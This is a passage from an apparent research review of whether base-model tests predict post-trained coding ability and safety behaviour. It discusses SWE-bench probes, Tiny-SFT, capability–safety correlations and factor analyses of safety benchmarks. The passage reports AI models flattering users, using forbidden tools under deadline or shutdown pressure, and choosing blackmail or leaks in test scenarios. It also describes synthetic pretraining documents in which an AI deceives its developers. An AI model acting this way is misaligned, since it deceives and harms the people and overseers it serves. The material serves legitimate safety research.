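The base models averaged 41% on one question set when shown all the options together. When the researchers instead scored each option separately by its likelihood, the average was 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. One wrong character can make a fix fail while hardly changing its likelihood. RuDE's formula would have the same weakness if researchers applied it literally to pairs that differ in a single detail.

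In *sampled continuations*, the base model continues from the decisive step for up to three steps. It gets K attempts, and a task counts as solved if any of them passes the tests. The researchers write the opening characters of the command to help with formatting. In one trial this raised the share of usable commands from 27% to 50%, so many of the base model's attempts still fail because of formatting errors.

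The table gives the rank correlations with post-trained SWE-bench Verified scores for the same ten pairs. DeepSWE is a separate benchmark with newly written programming tasks.

| Probe | Built from DeepSWE runs | Built from SWE-bench Verified runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte | 0.964 | 0.915 |
| Multiple choice | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| Continuations, 16 attempts | 0.952 | 0.988 |
| Continuations, 32 attempts | 0.951 | 0.906 |

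The paper's main figures are 0.964, 0.903 and 0.988, the best result in this table for each probe. The last two come from runs on SWE-bench, which is also used to measure the outcome. If a base model's pretraining data included SWE-bench problems and their solutions, that could raise both its probe score and its later benchmark score, and OpenAI has described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated. The 0.964 is better evidence because it comes from DeepSWE rather than SWE-bench.

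The DeepSWE probes were worse at predicting performance on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The correlations were 0.833 for bits per byte, 0.796 for multiple choice and 0.930 for continuations with 32 attempts. Much of the drop comes from Kimi K2, which ranks fourth of the ten models on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on Terminal-Bench, so no single measure of potential could predict both ranks correctly.

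Yu and colleagues object that short programming benchmarks leave out the long interaction agents have to manage. Their own probes also omit most of it, because by the decisive step a far stronger model has already explored the code and often found the fault, so the base model only has to complete the task.

### APTBench and its faulty questions

APTBench, an earlier benchmark published by Qin and colleagues in 2025, was also designed to estimate a base model's potential as an agent, using questions drawn from software engineering and online research. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of its software questions, using an automated review with a rubric they developed with AI help. They judged 727 (43%) invalid because the official answer was wrong or wasn't the only correct one. Among questions about handling errors, the share was 90%. One of the invalid questions has two identically worded options,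 but only one counts as correct.

Yet APTBench predicted the ten post-trained models' SWE-bench Verified scores about as well as the new multiple-choice probe. The rank correlation was 0.879 for APTBench's software section and 0.903 for its research section, compared with 0.867 and 0.903 for the two versions of the new probe. Even the error-handling questions reached 0.770. The test-writing questions reached only 0.316, although fewer than half of them were invalid.

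The best predictor in APTBench was word overlap with reference answers on research tasks in Chinese. Its correlation with SWE-bench Verified was 0.988, higher than that of any probe built from DeepSWE runs. Word overlap on these tasks is unlikely to measure the ability to fix software bugs. With 19 component scores and only ten models, one score could easily have a very high correlation by chance, especially if most of the scores partly reflect general ability. A high correlation across so few models therefore doesn't show that a test measures what it was designed to measure. Valid questions are still useful because a developer can interpret their scores and has more reason to trust them on a new kind of model.

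### What ten models can establish

Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a standard approximation shows how wide they would be. It converts the correlation to

z = ½ · ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For ρ = 0.964 and n = 10, z is 2.00 and the standard error is 0.38. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 0.99.

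| Base-model test | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte at the decisive step | 0.964 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Bits per byte over all steps | 0.915 | 0.67 to 0.98 |
| RepoBench XFirst | 0.830 | 0.42 to 0.96 |
| HumanEval | −0.394 | −0.82 to 0.31 |

The new probe is clearly better than HumanEval. Its advantage over RepoBench is plausible but unproven, and so is the benefit of using only the decisive step rather than averaging over the whole run. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two tests are equally good, particularly when the same ten models took both. But in this case the difference comes down to very little. With ten models and no ties, the rank correlation is

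ρ = 1 − Σd²/165,

where d is the gap between a model's predicted and actual rank. The squared gaps add up to 6 for the decisive step and 14 for all steps. Restricting the probe to the decisive step corrected the order of two pairs: DeepSeek V4 Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Kimi K2 and Qwen3.5-35B. The second pair finished only 2.1 points apart on SWE-bench Verified.

Several other models were just as close. Three scored between 78% and 81%, three between 69% and 72%, and two between 57% and 61%. A test that put these groups in the right order, but ordered the models within each group at random, would have an average correlation of about 0.95. Any higher correlation depends on the order of models less than 3 points apart, which different agent software could easily change.

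A second problem is that developer, model size and recipe all vary together. A larger group of models would narrow the intervals but wouldn't fix this. The ten models come from seven developers. Three are from NVIDIA and two from DeepSeek, and the larger model did better for both companies. A company that is good at pretraining is probably good at post-training too, so a probe's scores could partly reflect the strength of the company. The choice of outcome is also somewhat arbitrary, since Yu and colleagues paired the Kimi K2 base model with its Thinking version while the RuDE study used the Instruct version.

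Size alone doesn't explain the results. Qwen3.5-35B scored 69% after post-training, while GLM-4.5-Air, which has three times as many parameters, scored 58%. The continuation probe ranked them correctly, at 25% and 11% with 32 attempts. But Qwen3.5 is also the newer model, and the comparison doesn't show how well release date would have predicted the results.

To separate the effect of the base model from that of the training recipe, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the base models on the same 16.8 billion tokens. Nemotron 3 Nano then scored 28.5% on SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron 3 Super 53.1% and Qwen3.5-35B 61.2%. All three probes predicted this order when the researchers built them from runs on a benchmark called SWE-Pro. When they used DeepSWE runs, which had produced the 0.964, the bits-per-byte and multiple-choice probes each ranked one pair in the wrong order. Measuring how accurate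 the probes are would require many more base models.

### Tiny-SFT: fine-tune briefly, then test

A developer can also work around a base model's formatting problems by giving it a small amount of post-training. In *No Second Run*, researchers at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI used this method, which they call *Tiny-SFT*, to monitor the pretraining of 801-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned saved checkpoints on 6.33 billion tokens of maths, science, code and instruction-following data, about 0.05% of the amount used in pretraining, and then ran benchmarks meant for post-trained models.

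During two long stretches of pretraining, the base model's average score hardly moved while the score after Tiny-SFT kept rising.

| Stretch of pretraining | Base-model average | Average after Tiny-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 7 trillion tokens | about 61 throughout | 65.3 to 66.8 |
| 8.1 to 11.5 trillion tokens | about 65 throughout | 70.5 to 72.9 |

A team looking only at base-model scores might have stopped training or changed the data for no good reason. But the two averages cover different benchmarks, so part of the contrast may come from the choice of tests. The researchers also didn't repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds, which makes small differences between neighbouring checkpoints unreliable, though the overall rise in each stretch is harder to dismiss.

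The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.80 across 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 across 10 later ones. The second correlation is low partly because the later checkpoints' base scores all fell within 1.2 points of each other, so small fluctuations could reorder them.

The number of pretraining tokens is a much better predictor here. Its rank correlation with the result after Tiny-SFT, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.96 in both groups. Within a single healthy training run, a developer could rank the checkpoints almost perfectly by token count. Tiny-SFT is more useful for showing whether training is still improving the model, and by how much.

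#### Comparing different base models

Age can't be used to rank base models from different developers, but ordinary benchmarks worked surprisingly well in a test of six such models. The researchers gave the same fine-tuning to all six, which had 26 to 35 billion parameters and included their own. The models ranked in exactly the same order by average score on 13 benchmarks before fine-tuning as by average score on 13 general benchmarks afterward.

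Both sets of benchmarks include MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and HumanEval. On five more specialized tests, covering long documents, factual recall and learning from new material, the rank correlation with the base-model averages was only 0.6, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning fell from third place to last. Ordinary benchmarks therefore seem good enough for predicting performance on similar benchmarks when every model gets the same recipe, but they are much less reliable for predicting performance on different kinds of tasks.

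A brief fine-tuning run can also rank models incorrectly if they learn at different rates. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, 801-30B-A3B scored 31% after 55 steps of fine-tuning and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40%. But 801 gained 8.6 points for every tenfold increase in steps, while Qwen3 gained 3.3. 801 was ahead by step 697 and finished at 49%, compared with 46% for Qwen3. A developer who compared them only at step 55 would have chosen the wrong model. Measuring each model at several points would show how quickly each improves, but it requires a longer run.

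The evidence that Tiny-SFT predicts the results of full post-training is weak. As validation, the researchers report that, after Tiny-SFT, Qwen3's base model beat the official post-trained version on 10 of 13 benchmarks. This shows that the fine-tuning data is good, but not that Tiny-SFT would rank several base models in the same order as a complete recipe with preference optimization and RL.

### The coverage principle

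Yu and colleagues use the *coverage principle*, which Chen and colleagues proposed in an ICLR 2026 paper, to explain why a test on a base model could predict performance after post-training. A base model has good coverage if it gives good responses a reasonable probability, even if it rarely produces them on the first try. Post-training can then make those responses more common.

Coverage can differ greatly from average accuracy. Suppose one base model always solves 40 of 100 problems and never solves the other 60, while a second solves each problem 10% of the time. The first model's accuracy is 40% and the second's is 10%, but with 32 attempts per problem, the first still solves 40 problems and the second solves about 97. RL can therefore reward correct answers from the second model on nearly every problem, but from the first on only 40.

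Yu and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues, who found that RL with automatically checked answers mostly makes a model better at finding solutions that the base model could already produce. Wu and colleagues found that such training improves the model's first attempt but loses more solutions than it gains when the model has many attempts. The question isn't settled, since other researchers report that longer RL runs do extend what a model can solve.

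The principle supports some probes better than others. Sampled continuations measure coverage fairly directly, because any fix that passes the tests counts. Bits per byte measures the probability of one particular text. At 0.1 bits per byte, a 500-byte fix has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, so the model would almost never sample it. Bits per byte therefore works as a probe only if a model that assigns a relatively high probability to this fix also does so for other correct fixes.

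Coverage also matters less for SFT, which can show a model responses it would almost never produce on its own. In *No Second Run*, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved no SWE-bench Pro tasks during the first 120 steps of fine-tuning but had reached 9% by step 1,922. Coverage measures only which behaviours are available, while the recipe determines which become common. When the target is a correct answer, nearly every recipe favours it. But a base model may give some probability to both a flattering reply and an honest one, and recipes can differ in which they favour.

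### When an existing checkpoint predicts better

Coverage doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, a model should improve most on the problems it already comes close to solving, but Duan found only a weak tendency of this kind in his maths experiments, which covered 18 post-training runs. The rank correlation between a model's pass rate on a problem before training and its average improvement on that problem was only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other. The average likelihood of a correct solution was no better a predictor, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.18. Random variation between runs can't explain such low correlations, since a perfect predictor could have reached more than 0.9.

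This is consistent with the strong results for comparing whole models. Averaging over hundreds of tasks cancels out much of what is peculiar to each one, and Yu and colleagues predicted final scores, which are easier to predict than improvements.

Duan then tried a different kind of predictor, another post-trained version of the same starting model from an unrelated training effort. For each run, he checked whether the new model improved on the same problems as that earlier version.

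| Predictor of a new run's improvements | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| One existing post-trained checkpoint | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| A larger model's pass rate | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Best signal from the starting model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| All signals combined | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The existing checkpoint beat the best signal from the starting model in 17 of the 18 runs. Part of its lead comes from a statistical artifact. If the starting model's pass rate on a problem happens to be measured too low, both post-trained versions will appear to have improved on it. When Duan used separate samples of the starting model to calculate the two improvements, the checkpoint's lead shrank but remained for both models. Its correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 for the best signal from the starting model. Averaging the improvements of seven other runs raised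 the correlation for the DeepSeek model from 0.54 to 0.67, although some of those runs were closely related to the one being predicted.

The DeepSeek model isn't strictly a base model, because DeepSeek had already fine-tuned it on a larger model's reasoning. All 18 runs also aimed to improve maths, so their agreement is weak evidence about the item-level pattern of a disposition such as sycophancy, which different training recipes may shift in different directions.

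A developer planning another maths run on a widely used model can apply Duan's method with only a few dozen answers per problem from the starting model and from one public checkpoint. The method doesn't require worked solutions or a larger model. But developers can't use it on a new base model until someone has post-trained that model.

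## How well capability factors predict safety scores

Observational scaling works for capabilities because models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a few factors can predict a score on a new test. Researchers have examined whether safety scores are similarly predictable by correlating them with capability factors and by looking for factors among the safety scores themselves. Nearly all of these studies take both capability and safety scores from post-trained models, so even a strong correlation doesn't show that base-model measurements can predict safety scores after post-training.

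### Capability correlations

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test in *Safetywashing*, using 27 base models and 26 chat models. The title is their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They standardized the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, ran PCA separately on the two groups, and used each model's score on the first component as its capability score. That component explained 78% of the variance in benchmark scores among base models and 71% among chat models.

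They define a safety benchmark's *capability correlation* as

capability correlation = ρ(capability score, safety score),

where ρ is the Spearman correlation across models. They report it as a percentage, so their 82% is a rank correlation of 0.82.

Ren and colleagues reverse safety scores where necessary so that higher always means safer. A negative capability correlation therefore means that more capable models behave less safely. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, give in to a mistaken user 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. Their safety scores are then 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and the capability correlation is −1.

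| Benchmark | What it measures | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | – |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Three bias tests | Stereotyped or unequal answers | −0.37 to 0.33 | – |
| Three attack tests | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safety training | −0.43 to −0.28 | – |
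| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical choices in text games | −0.50 | – |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 | – |

Scores on tests of moral and factual knowledge have a high positive correlation with capability, while scores on tests of what a model tends to do correlate negatively. More capable models are better at recognizing the ethical answer, but in this sample they were also more likely to flatter. The same pattern appeared in tests of following simple rules, where the correlation was 0.42 in ordinary cases and 0.16 when the user tried to talk the model out of the rule.

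Ren and colleagues propose this distinction between knowledge and propensities but warn against relying on it without measuring each benchmark. The sign of a correlation isn't enough to tell the two apart. WMDP tests knowledge, but its correlations are strongly negative only because knowing more counts as less safe.

Ruan and colleagues include TruthfulQA among the eight capability benchmarks from which they calculate their factors, while Ren and colleagues treat it as a safety benchmark in *Safetywashing*. Using Ruan and colleagues' factors to predict TruthfulQA scores would therefore mean predicting a score partly from itself. The correlation between capability and TruthfulQA scores also depends on which models are sampled. *Safetywashing* includes eight sizes of Qwen1.5, where TruthfulQA scores rise with size, but no Pythia models, where they fall.

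### A negative correlation can still predict

Ren and colleagues describe the correlations for sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI as low, because a developer can't improve these scores just by making a model more capable. But for forecasting, only the size of a correlation matters, not its sign. In the chat models, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so the capability score predicted sycophancy about as well as one capability benchmark typically predicts another.

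With 26 models, the approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.84 to −0.38 for sycophancy and from −0.74 to −0.14 for MACHIAVELLI. The true uncertainty is larger, because models of different sizes from the same family aren't independent. MACHIAVELLI scores also varied little between models, so even a correct ranking might not matter much.

The capability score predicted sycophancy no better than training compute did. Ren and colleagues could estimate compute for 21 of the 26 chat models, and compute's correlation with the sycophancy score was −0.67, the same as the capability score's. On MACHIAVELLI, the capability score was the better predictor, with a correlation of −0.50 compared with −0.32 for compute.

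#### From base-model capability to post-trained sycophancy

The published capability scores also allow a rough forecast from base models, which the paper doesn't attempt. Each of the 26 chat models has a counterpart among the 27 base models, although a few of the chat models come from a slightly later release. Across these pairs, the capability scores of the base and chat models have a rank correlation of 0.95.

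If x is the base model's capability, y the chat model's capability and z the chat model's sycophancy score, the correlation between x and z must lie within

ρ_xy · ρ_yz ± √((1 − ρ_xy²)(1 − ρ_yz²)).

With ρ_xy = 0.95 and ρ_yz = −0.67, this gives −0.64 ± 0.23, or a range from about −0.86 to −0.41. So in this sample, base-model capability must have predicted the chat models' sycophancy rankings at least moderately well. But the result covers only one sycophancy test and models from 2023 and early 2024, each trained with its developer's own recipe.

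### Newer models under pressure

The link is much weaker in later tests of agents. *PropensityBench* gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one permitted and one forbidden. The instructions describe the harm that the forbidden tool would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error, and up to 12 messages put the agent under increasing pressure, such as a deadline or a threat to shut it down. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool.

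The 12 post-trained models did this in 47% of scenarios on average, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked whether they were allowed to use the tool, the models answered correctly more than 99% of the time, so a test of whether models know the rule would have given all 12 nearly the same score.

Across 12 models, safety on PropensityBench had a correlation of about 0.10 with Chatbot Arena Elo ratings. *PropensityBench* describes general capability as largely decoupled from propensity, but 12 models are too few to establish that. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.50 to 0.64, so the true correlation could be substantial in either direction.

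Even a model's rate of the same behavior without pressure was an imperfect predictor of its rate under pressure. The rank correlation between the two rates, calculated from the published table, is about 0.64. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the third-lowest rate without pressure (4%) but the second-highest under pressure (78%).

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several safety tests on the same post-trained models, starting with up to 22 released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability as the average of standardized scores on MMLU and GPQA. In one test, each model made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did so 85% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini 1%.

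Across 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding this behavior. The researchers then added 19 more models.

| Models | Correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks |
|---|---|
| Original 21 | −0.44 |
| 19 added models | 0.07 |
| All 40 | −0.16 |

The data don't support the conclusion that this danger has disappeared in newer models. The 95% interval for the change in the correlation runs from −0.25 to 0.78, which includes zero. The interval for the original correlation, from −0.85 to 0.09, also includes zero, so there may have been no relationship to begin with.

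A comparison within the original group is firmer. Among the 20 models with both scores, capability correlated at 0.60 with success on multi-step retail tasks and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The interval for the difference between these correlations, 0.49 to 1.48, is well above zero, so capability doesn't predict safe behavior in the same way it predicts task success.

#### How small samples mislead

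Wang and colleagues also compared safety tests with each other. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of other agents' actions are unsafe, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the ability to recognize harmless records had a correlation of only 0.02 with safety on AgentHarm. In the first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between judging well and behaving well.

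A quarter of random seven-model sets drawn from the 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between MMLU and recognizing harmless records fell from 0.85 to 0.16 when the sample grew from the first nine models to 20. Many published comparisons of safety scores include no more models than these smaller samples.

#### How the scoring formula creates a correlation

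The same answers can produce a strong capability correlation or none, depending on the formula that turns them into a score. On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for the official score, F1, and 0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model judged correctly. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time gets

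F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

Ren and colleagues found the same problem in measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Across chat models, it had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

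AgentHarm has a different weakness, which is that it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1 8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models in the audit, had the best AgentHarm score. That score may partly reflect inability to complete the tasks, in which case a more capable version with the same disposition would score worse.

### Differences between developers

Models of similar capability from different developers often behave very differently. Wang and colleagues found that, at almost the same level of capability, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. They also compared seven developers with at least three models each. After adjusting for capability, they estimated that differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the models' ranks for blackmail and leaks (effect size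 0.34) and somewhat more than half for resisting attack prompts (0.57).

*PropensityBench* found a similar split. The four OpenAI models it tested used the forbidden tool in 10.5% to 46% of scenarios, and the three Google models did so in 68% to 79%.

In the audit, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was 0.71 among five Anthropic models and 0.59 among eight from OpenAI, but −0.90 among five Qwen models and −1.00 among four from Mistral. These groups are tiny, so the individual values mean little, but the results give some reason to doubt that it would work to give each developer its own starting point, as *Sloth* does for model families, and have all developers share the same slope. If the signs really do differ between developers, a small model from a new developer wouldn't show whether its larger models will be safer or less safe.

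Pooling different groups can also create a correlation by itself. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of −0.47 between MMLU accuracy and the success rate of attacks. Removing each model's average and each language's average shrank the correlation to −0.03. Models were not noticeably harder to attack in the languages where their MMLU accuracy was unusually high for them.

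Developers differ in pretraining data, post-training recipe and much else, so these comparisons can't identify which factor produces the differences in safety scores. They do show that a capability score leaves out much of the information needed to forecast safety.

### Looking for factors among safety scores

Safety scores might predict one another even if capability predicts them poorly. If models that avoid flattery also avoid other bad behavior, a researcher could extract safety factors and use them as capability factors are used.

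After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to attack prompts across 19 models. The 95% interval, which allows for differences between developers, runs from 0.17 to 0.97. But both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the result only shows one measure of a behavior predicting another measure of the same behavior.

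*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models and found that benchmarks for the same capability generally agreed, but those with the same safety label often didn't. It cautions that this doesn't necessarily make the safety benchmarks bad, because a label such as "fairness" may cover several distinct behaviors.

Three factor analyses have reached three different answers.

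#### One factor, three factors or none

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 post-trained models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including sycophancy, manipulation and resistance to shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5, the only grader, scored every response from 1 to 5. The first principal component explained 60% of the variance and the second 8%.

Petrova and Burden used *parallel analysis* to decide how many components to keep. This method compares each component with those from random tables of the same size. With 24 models and 37 behaviors, a first component would need to explain about 14% of the variance to exceed chance level. Only the first component passed this test, and they call it a general alignment factor, by analogy with general intelligence in people.

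Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used eight existing benchmarks. They first estimated each model's level on each benchmark with a formula from educational testing:

P(safe response) = σ(a · (θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's level, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates models. When θ equals b, the model responds safely half the time. When a = 2 and θ is one unit above b, it responds safely 88% of the time.

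The researchers then ran a factor analysis on the levels of 134 chat models. A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance and fit badly, while a three-factor model explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness was only 0.01. Different criteria for choosing the number of factors gave different results, and the only conclusion the researchers consider robust is that there are at least two.

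Wang and colleagues ran PCA on three agent-safety scores and two knowledge tests across 18 models. The first component had to explain about 44% of the variance to beat chance. It explained 49% with raw scores but 41% with ranks, and its composition changed when they left out Meta's models, so they retained no factor.

| Study | Models | Scores analysed | Who graded the responses | Factors retained |
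|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 behaviors | One language model for everything | 1 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | Each benchmark's own method | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 | 3 safety and 2 knowledge tests | Each benchmark's own method | 0 |

#### Why the answers differ

Factor analysis can find a factor only if several scores in the table reflect it. The audit's three safety tests target different behaviors, so its failure to find a safety factor is weak evidence that none exist. The truthfulness factor in the eight-benchmark study depends partly on TruthfulQA, which Ren and colleagues found to be closely tied to capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* instead tests honesty by putting the model under pressure, and honesty measured this way may have more in common with the other behaviors it tests.

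The eight benchmarks also include one that penalizes refusing harmless requests. Models that scored well on two of the tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. None of the six categories in *Pressure Reveals Character* is devoted to overcaution. In a suite with few tests for overcaution, a generally cautious model can score well on everything, and its caution may be mistaken for general alignment.

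Using the same judge for every score can create a shared factor. If the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, favors a model's style in its grading, all 37 of that model's scores may rise together. Petrova and Burden compared the judge with human raters on 50 scenarios, and their scores correlated at 0.84. But the judge and the human raters rarely identified the same failures (F1 = 0.11), which one might expect if the judge were partly grading a general impression.

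Separate judges can create separate factors in the same way. The three factors found by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues match exactly three kinds of grading. Language models grade all four benchmarks in the refusal factor, smaller trained scoring models grade the two in the truthfulness factor, and a search for matching text grades the two in the contextual-harm factor. This could be a coincidence, since the benchmarks also differ in content. But Do-Not-Answer, one of the two benchmarks in the truthfulness factor, tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so its content would seem to belong in the refusal factor. Regrading all the responses with one judge would help show whether the factors come from the grading or the content.

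The study covers 37 behaviors but only 24 models, from just nine developers. A company that works hard on safety probably works on many behaviors at once, which would produce a general factor even if the behaviors had nothing else in common. Petrova and Burden raise this possibility. A larger and more varied group is more likely to include models that reliably refuse harmful requests but are often untruthful, or the reverse.

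Capability may also account for part of the general factor. Across 19 models, the factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This is the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found for sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI. Training priorities may have changed between the two groups of models, or the companies with the most capable models may now also do the most safety training. The grading scale could also contribute, because a response must be both helpful and appropriate to earn a 5, and more capable models are usually more helpful.

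#### From factors to forecasts

A factor that summarizes known scores doesn't necessarily predict new ones. Petrova and Burden suggest that a model's general alignment score might predict its behavior on untested problems. One could test this by leaving out one behavior, estimating the factor from the other 36, and predicting the missing behavior in new models. Kearns ran this kind of test for capabilities, but none of these three factor analyses did so for safety.

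Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did make predictions for models left out of their fit, but only on benchmarks they had already analysed. They needed only about ten questions to reproduce the full rankings on three of the eight benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, because they chose each question according to the model's earlier answers. Researchers can therefore measure a known disposition in a finished model with far fewer questions, and perhaps track it during post-training.

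In their data, short tests of 40 questions could distinguish all but 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs of models. Within each of those 41 pairs, the two models had nearly the same average level on every benchmark, but they typically received different grades on 1,052 of about 5,000 questions. Some of these differences are noise, since about 3% of the grades on one benchmark and 25% on TruthfulQA changed when the researchers repeated the tests on the same models. But some probably reflect real differences in how the models respond to individual questions, which a forecast of averages would miss.

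## Base-model dispositions under a fixed post-training recipe

Safety differences between developers' models are hard to interpret because both the base model and the post-training recipe vary. Several teams have controlled for this by making base models that differ in one respect, giving them all the same post-training, and comparing the results. Prediction is easiest in this setting, so a base-model test that can't rank models given the same recipe is unlikely to rank models given different ones.

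### Four models that differ only in text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models behave worse because their training data contains so many descriptions of AI behaving badly. They compared four base models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and midtrained on 50 billion. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text after filtering out most text about AI, which removed about 9% of the documents. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers, in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

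The test has 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which a model picks the misaligned action. For 2,671 scenarios, the synthetic documents describe similar situations, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 are held out and have no matching documents. Midtraining included multiple-choice questions, so the base models could answer in the required format.

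All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of SFT on 2.15 million conversations from the Olmo 3 recipe and DPO on about 270,000 pairs, without RL. The table gives the misalignment rates, measured without a system prompt for the post-trained models.

| Text about AI | Base | Post-trained | Base, held-out questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
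| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 40% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Misaligned text added | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
| Aligned text added | 9% | 13% | 6% | 10% |

The best base model was still the best after post-training, by a wide margin. But the worst base model, the one trained on misaligned text, ended up better than both the filtered and the unfiltered models. The rank correlation between the first two columns is only 0.4. The post-trained order was the same on both sets of questions and under all four system prompts Tice and colleagues tried, so prompt wording doesn't explain the reversal. Chance differences between training runs might explain it, because the researchers' budget allowed only one run per model.

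The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. However, the misalignment rate of the model trained on misaligned text fell sharply early in midtraining, while they were still training it on misaligned documents, and they have no clear explanation for this.

#### When the text arrives

Tice and colleagues also made versions in which the synthetic documents appeared only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of continued pretraining. These rates are for the questions with matching documents.

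| When the text was added | Aligned text: base | Aligned text: post-trained | Misaligned text: base | Misaligned text: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Final billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Text added late in training changed the base model's answers more than text spread throughout training, but less of the change survived post-training. A developer choosing among the three aligned versions by their base-model rates would have picked the one at 0.9% over the one at 9.2%, but the one at 9.2% did slightly better after post-training. Among the misaligned versions, the surprising improvement over the unfiltered model occurred only when the text was present from the start of training.

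The published tables cover 11 base models, including three more versions that combine filtering and aligned text. The rank correlation between base and post-trained rates is 0.82 across all 11 models, but 0.03 among the six trained on aligned text. The base-model test distinguished models trained on aligned documents from the others, but it did not usefully rank the models within that group.

The large differences between the models survived post-training partly because it mostly didn't target the behaviors being tested. Its safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, whereas the scenarios test deception, power-seeking and similar behavior. Post-training aimed at those behaviors might have brought all four models to similar rates. Olmo 3 7B, whose recipe the researchers copied without its RL stage, had a rate of 15% on the same questions, close to the best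 of their four models. Because it had both the RL stage and different pretraining data, the comparison can't show why it did so well.

Post-training removed most of the differences between the base models in traits such as narcissism, as measured by a personality test. Fine-tuning the post-trained models on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four broadly misaligned, and none of the four kinds of pretraining data gave consistent protection.

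### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used the same synthetic documents in a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model. One version of the pretrained model was trained on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned documents, and a third on neither. Each version then went through SFT and RL on maths, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

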